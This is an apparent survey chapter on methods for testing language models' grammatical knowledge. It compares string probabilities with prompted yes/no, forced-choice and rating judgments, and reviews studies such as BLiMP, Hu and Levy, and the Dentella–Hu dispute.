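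Some sentences in BLiMP are implausible. In theory this doesn't affect the comparison within a pair, because both sentences convey the same message, but the model's probabilities may be less reliable for sentences unlike anything in its training text. Templates also repeat a few structures with different words, so 1,000 pairs from one template provide less evidence than 1,000 independently written pairs would.

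*SLING* (2022), a Chinese benchmark, takes sentence structures from about two million words of real text and uses handwritten rules to make pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from them. This avoids the nonsense sentences of an earlier Chinese benchmark. But a sentence from published text may also be in a model's training data, while its altered partner is not. That could make the grammatical sentence more probable for reasons unrelated to grammar.

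### Ungrammatical, odd and nonsensical sentences

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, object to the inference from minimal pairs itself. They argue that if all the bad sentences in a test are ungrammatical, lower probabilities will coincide with ungrammaticality, but this doesn't show that probability measures grammaticality in particular. They compare probability to a taster's look of disgust. If the dishes differ only in salt content, disgust will indicate too much salt, but in other meals the cause could be too much oregano.

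To test this, they took 50 ordinary sentences and made four variants of each by changing the last words. "John was craving a glass of cold water" became:

- "cold beer", which is grammatical but less frequent;
- "water cold", which is ungrammatical;
- "cold tears", which is grammatical but odd;
- "cold laptops", which is grammatical but nonsensical, since nobody can drink a laptop.

They measured how much each change raised the sentence's surprisal, its negative log probability. They reasoned that if probability is a good indicator of grammaticality, "water cold" should cause the largest increase, followed by "cold laptops", "cold tears" and "cold beer". They tested eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from families including Gemma, Qwen and OLMo.

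The less frequent grammatical variants did not significantly increase surprisal in any of the eight models, while the ungrammatical, odd and nonsensical variants significantly increased it in all of them. Surprisal did not differ significantly between the ungrammatical and odd variants in seven models, and in the eighth the odd variants were more surprising. The nonsensical variants were more surprising than the ungrammatical ones in every model, by 2.3 to 4.7 units after adjusting for word length and frequency. Leivada and colleagues define surprisal in bits, so the nonsensical variants were about 5 to 27 times less probable.

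The standard reply comes from Hu and colleagues, who argued that the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap when pooled because the sentences convey different messages. This explains the lack of a cutoff in Leivada and colleagues' data, but it doesn't fully answer them, because they compared each variant with the same original sentence.

The theory can also explain this comparison. "Water cold" keeps the original message but adds an error, while "cold laptops" is grammatical but expresses something people almost never want to say. The theory doesn't imply that the error must lower the probability more than the unusual message does. Only the ungrammatical variants form minimal pairs with the originals in Hu and colleagues' sense, and on those pairs the models gave the expected result on average.

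The experiment is also limited to one kind of grammatical error, as Leivada and colleagues acknowledge. The error is placing the adjective after the noun, which is normal in Spanish and other languages that the models may have learned. This could have made "water cold" less surprising than other errors would be.

Part of the objection still stands, because a difference in probability indicates a grammatical contrast only if the researcher already knows that the sentences differ in grammar and little else. An English speaker can tell which of "water cold" and "cold laptops" breaks a rule and which is nonsense, but nobody could tell from their probabilities alone. The theory explains why a model that knew the difference might still produce such probabilities, but it doesn't show that the model knows it.

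Leivada and colleagues argue that models may give "water cold" a low probability simply because the pattern was rare in the training data. The low probability therefore doesn't show that a model has learned a rule about adjectives. They recommend checking conclusions drawn from probabilities with other methods, including probes of the models' internal representations.

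## What does asking a model for a judgment test?

A researcher can ask a model whether "water cold" breaks a rule or is merely strange, which probabilities alone could not show. Linguists question native speakers in a similar way. However, the model's answer depends on how it handles the question as well as on its knowledge of grammar.

### Four kinds of question

In a yes/no prompt, the model judges one sentence. Hu and Levy ask "Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?", give a sentence such as "Every child has studied", and end with "Respond with either Yes or No as your answer." In their forced-choice prompt, they give both sentences of a minimal pair, numbered 1 and 2, and ask "Which sentence is a better English sentence?"

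In a third format, the model rates sentences. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) uses the question "How acceptable is each sentence as natural English?", with a scale from 1 ("completely impossible") to 5 ("completely natural"). The model rates twelve sentences at a time, and the two sentences of a pair never appear together.

The fourth format lets the model answer freely. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) includes the question "Analyse this sentence linguistically: precutatording aferts can be retrous." Experts grade each reply against an ideal answer that the question's author wrote.

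The question format can change the result a great deal. Tang and Qu gave three models 348 sentence pairs from BLiMP, each of which about 20 people had already judged. Besides forced choice and ratings, they used a label check, in which they told the model which sentence BLiMP labels acceptable and asked whether most native speakers would agree. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each model agreed with the majority of the human judges.

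| | Forced choice | Label check | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 95.3 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 94.0 | 91.7 | 82.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 93.7 | 84.1 | 81.2 |

A single human judge agreed with the majority on 86.9% of the pairs. GPT-6 Luna did better than one person in the forced choice and worse in the other two formats, with the same pairs and parameters. Ties may explain part of the drop for ratings, because a model can give both sentences the same number.

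Forced choice also did better than yes/no questions in Pasternak (2026), *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, which used capitals and other marks to test whether models know which word to stress. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a natural reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, got the best result, 95.3%, with a forced-choice prompt. Yes/no prompts generally did worse, and they fell to about chance when strings of symbols such as "$:#" replaced the usual marks. Pasternak suggests that seeing both sentences makes it clearer what the question is about. Forced choice seems to be the more sensitive format with people too.

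### Two ways to score an answer

Researchers can let the model write its answer and read the text, or they can compare the probabilities of the permitted answers, such as "Yes" and "No", at the start of the reply. The second method requires no interpretation of free text and shows how strongly the model favors one answer. But it ignores all other tokens, and an instruction-tuned model may be about to begin with "Sure" or "I think" instead.

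Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the two methods conflict for six instruction-tuned models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. The written answer differed from the answer with the most probable first token on 9.0% to 51.4% of the questions, depending on the model. Llama 2 7B had the highest conflict rate, and it scored 41.0% when graded on its written answers and 34.9% when graded on its most probable first tokens. The larger Llama 2 70B had a conflict rate of 13.2%.

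On survey questions about public issues, the rate for Llama 2 7B reached 66.2%, partly because the model often refused to answer. Models are unlikely to refuse a question about verb agreement, so the MMLU figures are probably a better guide for grammar tests.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways in which first-token scoring fails. A reply may begin "I believe the answer is A", so its first token isn't one of the options. Or it may begin "A possible answer could be C", where the first token looks like option A but is an article.

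Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. They asked models to predict how many of 100 readers would answer an exam question correctly, choosing from five numbers. Their prompt quoted the exam question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. In one case, Qwen3-4B gave "A" a probability of almost 1 and the five numbers a combined probability of about five in a trillion. The model was about to answer the exam question before making its forecast. A program that compares only the five numbers still returns a forecast, and its output doesn't show the problem.

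Averaged over three Qwen3 models, these forecasts had an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing. When Guo and colleagues started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUC rose to 0.62. They recommend adding up the probabilities of the permitted answers and treating a total below one half as a warning. But comparing the answers can be informative even when the total is low. In another of their tests, "True" and "False" typically had a combined probability below one ten-millionth, yet comparing the two gave AUCs of 0.66 and 0.86 on two sets of questions.

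The methods can also conflict when the reply has the right format. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.4, comparing the two probabilities always yields "Yes", but a model that picks its reply at random according to those probabilities will write "No" four times in ten. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) works out the mathematics of such conflicts for tests of whether models use the right pronouns for people. Making the model always write its most probable token removes this source of conflict.

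*Look at the Text* (2024) recommends reading the model's written answer rather than its probabilities, because the written answer changes less when the prompt changes. This makes sense if the aim is to learn what the model would tell a user. But a single written answer doesn't show how close the decision was, and correcting for some biases requires the probabilities.

### What a correct answer takes besides grammar

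To answer Hu and Levy's yes/no question, a model must first treat it as a question, which a base model may not do. It must then interpret "good" as "grammatical", since a dull or false sentence can still be grammatical. Asking whether the sentence is "grammatical" would be more precise, but the answer would then depend on how the model interprets a technical term that many people also use for spelling and style.

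The model must also use the sentence when it predicts the answer, although other text may come between the two. Hu and Levy varied this by placing the sentences before the question in one version of their prompt and after it in others. Tang and Qu put twelve pairs into each forced-choice prompt, so their models also had to avoid mixing up the pairs.

Finally, the model must turn its judgment into a label. "1" and "2" are arbitrary, so the model has to connect each number to the right sentence. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment by Robinson et al. in which GPT-3 gave "A" the highest probability for both orders of the same list, so its choice of letter didn't show which option it preferred.

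A wrong answer can come from a failure at any of these steps, so it is weak evidence that the model lacks the grammatical knowledge. A series of correct answers is stronger evidence that the model has it, unless biases or memorized answers could explain them.

### Biases toward an answer

Dentella, Günther and Leivada reported in 2023 that the three models they tested were biased toward answering "yes" when asked whether a sentence was grammatical. A model that always answers "yes" scores 50% on a test with equal numbers of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, because it is right about every grammatical sentence and wrong about every ungrammatical one.

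Some models instead tend to answer "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models about legal texts in several ways. One version offered two options, such as "valid" and "void", and another asked only "Is this clause valid?" On the English questions, GPT-4o chose the second option 37% of the time when it saw both, but gave the equivalent answer, "no", 63% of the time. The other four models also shifted toward "no". The German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern.

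Braun concludes that the models favor the word "no" whatever it means, because most of them also seemed to say it more often when the question began "Do you disagree". But the comparison is mismatched. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, whereas Braun compares the number of these answers with the number of times the model had chosen "void". All five models said "no" less often than they had chosen "valid". The English results therefore look more like a tendency to reject whatever claim the question contains. They could also reflect a preference for the first option in a list, since the two-option version always listed the same option first.

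*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models were strongly biased toward answering "yes" and others toward "no". The models with extreme biases included current reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

### Removing a position bias

In a forced choice, a model may favor whichever sentence comes first. The usual precaution is to ask twice and swap the sentences the second time. Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

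| | P("A") | P("B") |
|---|---|---|
| The good sentence is A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The good sentence is B | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The model answers "A" both times, so it is right once and wrong once. Swapping the order has exposed the bias, but a score based on the written answers would still be 50% for this pair. Pasternak instead adds the log probabilities of the two correct answers and compares the total with that of the two wrong ones:

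correct answers: ln 0.9 + ln 0.4 = −1.02

wrong answers: ln 0.1 + ln 0.6 = −2.81

The correct answers have the higher total, so the model passes. Each total contains one "A" and one "B", so a constant preference for "A" raises both equally. A model that gave "A" a probability of 0.8 in both orders, and so had no preference between the sentences, would get two equal totals. The bias cancels only partly if it is stronger in one order than in the other.

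Pasternak scores yes/no questions in the same way. Suppose a model answers "Yes" with a probability of 0.95 for the good sentence and 0.80 for the bad one. The log probabilities of the correct answers, "Yes" and then "No", total ln 0.95 + ln 0.20 = −1.66, and those of the wrong answers total ln 0.05 + ln 0.80 = −3.22. The model passes, although it would probably answer "Yes" if asked about the bad sentence alone. This score therefore measures whether the model ranks the two sentences correctly, not whether it can judge one sentence by itself.

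### Wording and examples

Researchers sometimes add an example to the prompt to show the model how to format its answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues tried an example that ended in "Answer: C". Llama 2 70B then chose C on about 85% of the survey questions, judged by its first tokens, compared with 32% when the prompt gave no example and told it to start with a single letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

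They also presented each question ten times with the options in different orders. For five of the six models, the written answers were more consistent than the first-token choices.

Much smaller changes can matter too. Guo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sanz-Guerrero et al. in which the handling of the space before an answer letter changed accuracy by up to 11%. Pasternak used two forced-choice prompts that differed slightly in their instructions and in whether the reply began "My answer is". Gemma 4 31B scored 91.7% with one and 95.3% with the other. With differences this large, results from one prompt can't reliably rank two models a few points apart.

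### Answers from linguistics texts

Linguists mark ungrammatical examples with an asterisk, and their papers and textbooks are almost certainly in the training data of large models. The BLiMP benchmark has also been public since 2020. A model may therefore give the right judgment on a famous example because it has learned what linguists wrote about it.

Tang and Qu's results fit this worry. In 19 of their 348 BLiMP pairs, no more than half of the human judges chose the sentence the benchmark labels acceptable. For instance, they split evenly between "James is pleasant to flee from", which is labeled acceptable, and "James is apt to flee from". On pairs whose label most people did not support, a single human judge went against the label 47% of the time, but the models did so only 9% to 20% of the time in the forced-choice task. In a newer Quebec French benchmark, the models went against such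 labels 38% to 46% of the time, close to the 50% for a single human judge.

Memorized labels would produce this pattern, since a newer benchmark is less likely to be in the training data. Good knowledge of standard English grammar would too, because linguists wrote the English labels to follow its rules. The two benchmarks also test different things, and the French one includes choices between words. The results don't settle which explanation is right.

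The surest precaution is to write new test items, as Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023) did for all four experiments in *Large linguistic models*. They updated the experiments in 2025 to include newer models.

### Trees and invented languages

Beguš and colleagues asked models to analyze sentences as a linguist would. One sentence was "Eliza wanted her cast out", which can mean that Eliza wanted a plaster cast removed or that she wanted a woman expelled. The researchers asked the models whether the sentence was ambiguous and, if so, for code that would draw a syntactic tree (a diagram of how words group into phrases) for each reading. String probability can't distinguish the two structures, because a string has one probability however many readings it has. A probe could only test for structures that its designer had defined in advance.

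In other tasks, the model had to produce trees of nested sentences and of questions such as "When do you think she will arrive?", in which "when" belongs with "arrive" but stands at the front. In the last task, the model was given 40 words of an invented language and had to state the rule behind their sounds. For one list, which included "affo", "uvvilis" and "pozzija", the rule was that fricatives, consonants such as f, v and z, become long between vowels.

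Each task had 30 items, and three graduate students in linguistics graded the answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that at least two graders marked correct.

| Task | o1 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trees for ambiguous sentences | 63 | 33 or lower |
| Trees for nested sentences | 87 | about 36 |
| Trees for moved words | 93 | 20 to 27 |
| Where a sound rule applies | 63 | below 14 |

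OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the only reasoning model of the four. It found the rule about fricatives, while Llama 3.1 proposed that consonants become long before any vowel, which the word "hao" contradicts. o1 also added a clause to "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented", so that its subject became "the worldview that the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote expressed". The new sentence is grammatical, though few readers could follow it.

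All four models almost always answered correctly when asked whether a sentence was ambiguous, but every test sentence was ambiguous, so always answering "yes" would have earned full marks. The tree diagrams are better evidence, although they also test whether a model can write the code for them. The older models' code often had errors, and Beguš and colleagues left out the arrows linguists usually draw, because the models could rarely produce them.

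Most native speakers have never drawn a syntactic tree, so failing to draw one is weak evidence that a model doesn't know English. A correct tree for a new sentence shows that the model can analyze the sentence's structure, but not that it relies on the same analysis when it writes. Tasks with invented languages instead test whether the model can work out a rule from the prompt. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) reverses this task by asking models to construct new languages.

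### Current models, with and without reasoning

Correcting ordinary mistakes is now too easy to separate models. In *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026), GPT-5 handled all 39 grammar errors correctly, and five other models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and the older GPT-4o, handled 38. A low token limit can also distort the results, because a model that uses all its tokens on hidden reasoning returns an empty reply, which a researcher could wrongly count as a grammar error. In the same test, with a limit of 1,500 tokens per answer, this happened to GPT-5 on 15 of 20 sentences. With 4,096 tokens, it answered 19.

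Models still differ on harder questions. Foster and colleagues tested 222 of the questions in both original and reworded form. On the original wording, Claude Fable 5 earned 72.3% of the possible marks, Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 59.9%. The questions also cover logic and literature, and some contain deliberately misleading assumptions, so these scores don't measure grammar alone. One question quotes the reply "Drop the lore man", which can mean either "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out", and an answer earns full marks only if it explains both meanings.

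Two families of open models allow a comparison of different kinds of training. The table gives the percentage of marks that human experts awarded.

| | Base | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (V3 Base, V3, R1) | 2.7 | 40.5 | 49.1 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2.5 | 34.9 | 29.7 |

The reasoning version did better in the DeepSeek family and worse in the Ministral one. Missing answers probably explain much of the Ministral result. In a second run with reworded questions, the Ministral reasoning version gave no answer 36% of the time. When Foster and colleagues left out those failures, it scored 29.8% with an automated grader, against 28.3% for the instruction-tuned version on the same questions.

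Foster and colleagues suggest that training after the base stage makes linguistic knowledge "accessible and usable". They also argue that this training adds skills piecemeal, without producing a general ability to analyze language. The base models' scores are weak evidence about their knowledge, because these models have not been trained to answer questions.

Letting a model reason before it answers also makes the test less like the one linguists give to people. Tang and Qu's prompts ask for a first impression, but a model that reasons can recall a textbook rule and apply it step by step. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), a study of how models judge generalizations about whole categories, switched off reasoning in Qwen3-8B to stay closer to the human task.

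### Which models still reveal their probabilities

The methods available to a researcher depend on what the model's developer provides:

| Access | Possible methods |
|---|---|
| Text only | Explicit judgments, scored by their text |
| Probabilities of likely output tokens | Explicit judgments, scored by text or by answer probabilities |
| The model's parameters | All of these, plus string probabilities and probes |

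Open models such as Gemma, Qwen and Llama belong in the last row because anyone can download their parameters. Researchers usually get less access to commercial models. Hu and Levy note that in 2023, two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI removed access to the probabilities of arbitrary tokens in one GPT-3.5 model.

Google officially introduced log probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025, as Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. They are no longer available for the Gemini 3 models, according to a reply to J_Kvt on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. J_Kvt found that they still worked for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

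OpenAI's models vary in their support for log probabilities. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users report getting them from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. Several of these models returned an error when users requested more than one candidate token, and comparing "Yes" with "No" requires two. According to an error message quoted in the thread, reasoning models don't support log probabilities. If that rule still holds, GPT-6.1 Sol can't provide them, because OpenAI's developer guide lists no setting for turning off its reasoning. GPT-6.1 Terra does have such a setting, so it might provide them.

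*MORABLES* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 did not provide token probabilities. GPT-4o provided them only for the 20 most likely tokens at each step. That is normally enough to compare two answer labels, but not to score a sentence the researcher supplies, because the sentence's next word may not be among the 20.

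## Do explicit judgments and string probabilities agree?

Explicit judgments and string probabilities often give conflicting results for the same model. Small models and base models usually score higher when tested with string probabilities, while some larger instruction-tuned models score as well or better when asked for explicit judgments.

### Four tasks and three prompts

Most later studies build on a comparison by Hu and Levy, who tested six models on four tasks. Three of the models were versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and the other three were OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families.

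| Task | Material | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items | Predict the last word |
| Word comparison | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview" | Prefer the plausible last word |
| Sentence judgment | 735 minimal pairs from SyntaxGym and BLiMP | Judge each sentence separately |
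| Sentence comparison | The same 735 pairs | Choose the better sentence |

The news items appeared in March 2023, after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorized them.

For every task, Hu and Levy compared a direct probability measurement with three prompts. In the sentence "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large wings", the direct measurement is the probability of "wings" given the preceding words. The simplest prompt adds a question before the sentence about which word is most likely to come next, but "wings" still comes straight after "large". Another prompt replaces the question with an instruction addressed to "a helpful writing assistant". The most complex prompt starts with the unfinished sentence, followed by a request for the best next word, and ends with "Answer:", so other text separates "wings" from the sentence. A model that followed all these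 requests perfectly would give "wings" the same probability every time.

The models fell well short of that. Direct measurement gave the best results in all but a few cases. The smallest Flan-T5 model predicted words best when given the instruction. The most complex prompt worked relatively well for the largest Flan-T5 model in word prediction and for the two newer OpenAI models in word comparison.

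Direct measurement has an obvious advantage in word prediction, because the models were trained on a similar task. The two sentence tasks reveal more about grammar. In the sentence-judgment task, the direct method only had to rank the two sentences of a pair, whereas a prompted model had to make "Yes" more probable than "No" for the good sentence and less probable for the bad one. A bias toward "Yes" could therefore lower only the prompted score. The sentence-comparison task is fairer because both methods choose between two sentences, and the direct method generally scored higher there too. Every model that did better than chance with prompts did better in this task than when it judged sentences separately.

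Hu and Levy also checked whether the methods agreed on individual items. For each pair, they used differences in log probability to measure how strongly each method favored the good option, and correlated these differences across pairs. The correlations were high for some combinations of task and prompt, but tended to weaken as the task became less like word prediction and the prompt less like a direct measurement. Since the sentences stayed the same across prompts, the wording of the request must account for some of the disagreement.

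They concluded that a model's failure on a prompt doesn't prove that it hasn't learned a grammatical rule. However, they tried only three prompts per task, included no examples in the prompts, and tested models that are now old.

### A dispute over 80 sentences

Researchers have disagreed about what counts as a fair test of two of the same OpenAI models. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) tested text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and an early version of ChatGPT on 80 English sentences. The sentences covered eight phenomena, including agreement, adjective order and nested clauses, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. The researchers asked each model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times per sentence, which gave 2,400 answers.

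The table shows the results in percent. The last two columns follow from each model's accuracy and its overall share of "yes" answers, because half the sentences were grammatical.

| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" to grammatical sentences | "Yes" to ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0 | 69 | 51 |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6 | 95 | 84 |
| ChatGPT | 57.0 | 82 | 68 |

Every model accepted grammatical sentences more often than ungrammatical ones, so the answers carried some information about grammar. But the models accepted most sentences of both kinds, and none did better than chance on the ungrammatical ones.

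Their answers also varied across repetitions, with a model giving its less common answer to a sentence an average of 1.84 times out of ten. The default settings probably explain some of this, because they make the choice among likely words partly random. Dentella and colleagues reply that such randomness should affect only the phrasing of an answer, since no sentence can be both grammatical and ungrammatical. To check whether unstable answers explained the low accuracy, they kept only each model's most common answer to each sentence. This made the bias worse, raising the share of "yes" answers from 74.7% to 85.0%.

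For comparison, 80 native English speakers judged the sentences, ten people for each phenomenon. They also saw each sentence ten times. They did not differ significantly from the models on grammatical sentences, but were much more accurate and more consistent on ungrammatical ones. Their accuracy improved with repetition.

Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules. They answered the objection that the models might not have understood the task by saying that a model normally warns the user when it can't carry out a request. The lack of a warning is weak evidence of understanding, because a model can misinterpret a question and still answer it fluently. They also argued, more convincingly, that if researchers may dismiss any human test that a model fails, nothing could count against the claim that models have humanlike linguistic abilities.

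Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, used a different test. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and compared the probabilities of the two. Both davinci models got all or nearly all the pairs right for every phenomenon except nested clauses. People had also done badly on nested clauses, with 47.1% accuracy. One of these sentences describes a stolen trophy that an athlete had won but leaves out the verb "won", which is easy to miss.

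So the same model could rank almost all the pairs correctly by probability while doing little better than guessing when asked about the sentences.

Hu and colleagues also report that the models' probabilities predict people's answers. The lower a sentence's surprisal relative to its counterpart, the more people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models. Much of this may reflect the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A model that ranks the pairs correctly gives each grammatical sentence a lower surprisal than its counterpart, and people mostly accept grammatical sentences. The correlations would therefore be negative even if the models' probabilities didn't reflect which errors people mind most.

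Some of the original labels were also questionable. People split into two groups on sentences that used "themselves" for a single person, and one group accepted all of them. 43% accepted sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had counted as ungrammatical. Hu and colleagues argue that these responses reflect real differences between speakers, and that people who accepted the sentences weren't necessarily distracted or tired.

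Finally, they repeated the prompting experiment with the instructions that people had seen, which asked for "C" if a sentence was correct and "N" if it was not. In the original study, the models had answered freely. With the new prompt, text-davinci-003 no longer favored "yes" but still scored near chance, so that bias wasn't its only problem. Two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, did better than the human participants even when scored against the original labels.

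Leivada, Günther and Dentella objected in *Reply to Hu et al.* (2024) that this was no longer the same experiment. Hu and colleagues had added so many sentences that less than half the material came from the original study, and they had replaced judgments of single sentences with comparisons. The best single cutoff that Leivada and colleagues found in the new probabilities classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003. They point out that the original accuracies were almost the same, at 59% and 56%.

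Leivada and colleagues also criticized how Hu and colleagues graded the prompted answers. One model's output was "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", which Hu and colleagues counted as a correct answer of "C". Leivada and colleagues doubt that anyone would accept such a reply from a person.

This last disagreement is factual, and anyone can settle it by recounting the answers. A few odd replies would hardly matter, but many could undermine the finding that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people. Whether "Gary still perhaps drives to work" is ungrammatical for most English speakers is also a factual question, although the answer may vary between groups.

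The larger disagreement is about how models should be assessed. Leivada and colleagues want a model to judge single sentences, as people can, while Hu and colleagues want a test that doesn't depend on understanding the phrase "grammatically correct". Neither side disputes that the davinci models answered the original question badly, or that their probabilities overlap when the sentences are pooled. Both sides expect that overlap, so it can't settle the disagreement. Leivada and colleagues are right, however, that the comparison with people is uneven. Nobody in this exchange asked people to choose between the two sentences of a pair, which would have made their task comparable to the models'.

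### Why small models do worse when asked

If answering a question takes abilities beyond grammar, switching from probabilities to prompts should lower the scores of models with fewer of those abilities more. Hu and Frank (2024) tested this idea, which comes from research on children, in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. Infants of six to nine months look toward objects that an adult names, long before they can say the words, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand.

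Hu and Frank distinguish task demands from the difficulty of the ability being tested. Larger numbers make the arithmetic in a test harder, while turning the sums into word problems also requires the test-taker to read. A test with lower task demands is therefore not necessarily more lenient.

They used 13 base models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For grammar, they compared string probabilities with a forced-choice prompt on 650 pairs from BLiMP and on the pairs that Hu and colleagues had made from Dentella's sentences. They measured the gap between the methods in log odds, where p is a method's accuracy:

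log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

demand gap = log odds for probability − log odds for prompting

Suppose a small model scores 75% by string probability and 52% when prompted, while a large one scores 80% and 72%. The gap in log-odds is about 1.02 for the small model and 0.44 for the large one.

The gap generally shrank as models grew, though the evidence for this was fairly weak in grammar (p = 0.046) and stronger in word prediction (p = 0.005). In the Pythia and OLMo families, the gap for grammar barely changed with size because all their models stayed close to chance when prompted, so the overall trend depends on the other families. All 13 models tested were base models, so the results don't show how much of the gap would remain after training to follow requests.

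Hu and Frank similarly compared choosing an answer with writing one in tests of reasoning. The gap in performance between the two shrank as models got larger in a test of number patterns, but model size had no significant effect on it in a test of trick questions.

They also followed one model, OLMo 7B, through ten stages of its training. Word prediction soon leveled off at a high value when measured directly, but kept improving more gradually when measured by prompting. A researcher who used only prompting would have concluded that the ability developed later than it did. They couldn't make the same comparison for grammar, because even the fully trained model did poorly when prompted.

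### What instruction tuning changes

Training a model to follow requests does not always close the gap between its explicit judgments and its string probabilities. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, each with 7 billion parameters, on about 2,000 sentence pairs that tested plausibility instead of grammar. The plausible sentence had the higher string probability in 71% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and the set of sentences. Falcon and MPT scored no better than chance on any of the four main prompts, even after instruction tuning.

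Mistral did better. The table shows its accuracy in percent on the hardest set, which included pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". People rated the plausible sentence higher in 95% of these pairs.

| Method | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| String probability | 82 | 73 |
| Forced choice | 63 | 84 |
| Yes/no, with "plausible" defined | 50 | 50 |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 46 | 61 |
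| Yes/no, without a definition | 14 | 46 |

Guessing would give 25% in the last row, where the model had to judge both sentences of a pair correctly, and 50% in the others.

Instruction tuning made Mistral's probabilities less accurate and its forced-choice answers much more accurate. The tuned model's best prompted score was about the same as the base model's probability score. Tuning may have mostly changed how Mistral could use knowledge it already had, though the two models could have reached similar scores by getting different pairs right.

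The drop in the probability score was smaller or absent in the other models and on easier sentences. But if a researcher tests only an instruction-tuned model, prompting may score higher than string probabilities partly because tuning has lowered the probability score.

Helpful context raised the probability of a surprising word more consistently than the probability of the whole sentence. "The girl had a little beak" makes sense if the girl has dressed up as a canary, but not if the previous sentence only calls her cute. In 100 items of this kind, the models gave the critical word ("beak") a higher probability after the helpful context at least 90% of the time. They gave the whole sentence a higher probability only 76% to 84% of the time. Kauf and colleagues suggest that the models quickly adjusted to the surprising word and then gave the rest of the sentence a high probability.

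### Comparing "yes" with "yes"

The way researchers score a yes/no answer can decide which method wins. Hu and Levy required a model to accept the good sentence and reject the bad one. Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, instead compared the probability of "Yes" for the two sentences:

P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

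A model can therefore pass even if it would answer "Yes" to both sentences, whereas Hu and Levy's rule would count "Yes" to the bad sentence as an error.

Ide and colleagues also tried a method between the two. They placed each sentence after the words "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" and measured the probability of the whole text. The model doesn't have to answer a question, but the added words may direct it toward grammar. The table shows percentage accuracy on all 67,000 BLiMP pairs.

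| Model | String probability | With introduction | Forced choice | Yes/no, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 79.6 | 84.4 | 77.4 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 77.1 | 83.5 | 81.9 | 88.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 82.5 | 84.0 | 76.5 | 84.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, instruction-tuned | 82.3 | 83.5 | 80.5 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2 57B | 80.4 | 83.9 | 80.8 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2 57B, instruction-tuned | 79.7 | 80.1 | 82.5 | 86.8 |

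The yes/no method beat string probability in five of the six models, all but the base version of Llama 3. Two of those five also did slightly better than the majority vote of 20 people, which had an accuracy of 88.6%. The base version of Qwen2 did best of all, so instruction tuning isn't always necessary.

These results count against a general rule that prompts underestimate what models know about grammar. They also suggest that part of the gap in Hu and Levy's sentence-judgment task came from requiring absolute answers. But the two studies also tested different models, so they don't show how much of the gap this requirement caused.

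Forced choice probably did worse than it could have. Ide and colleagues asked about each pair only once, in a random order, and counted the model's written choice. They found that a preference for one of the answer letters explained some of the errors.

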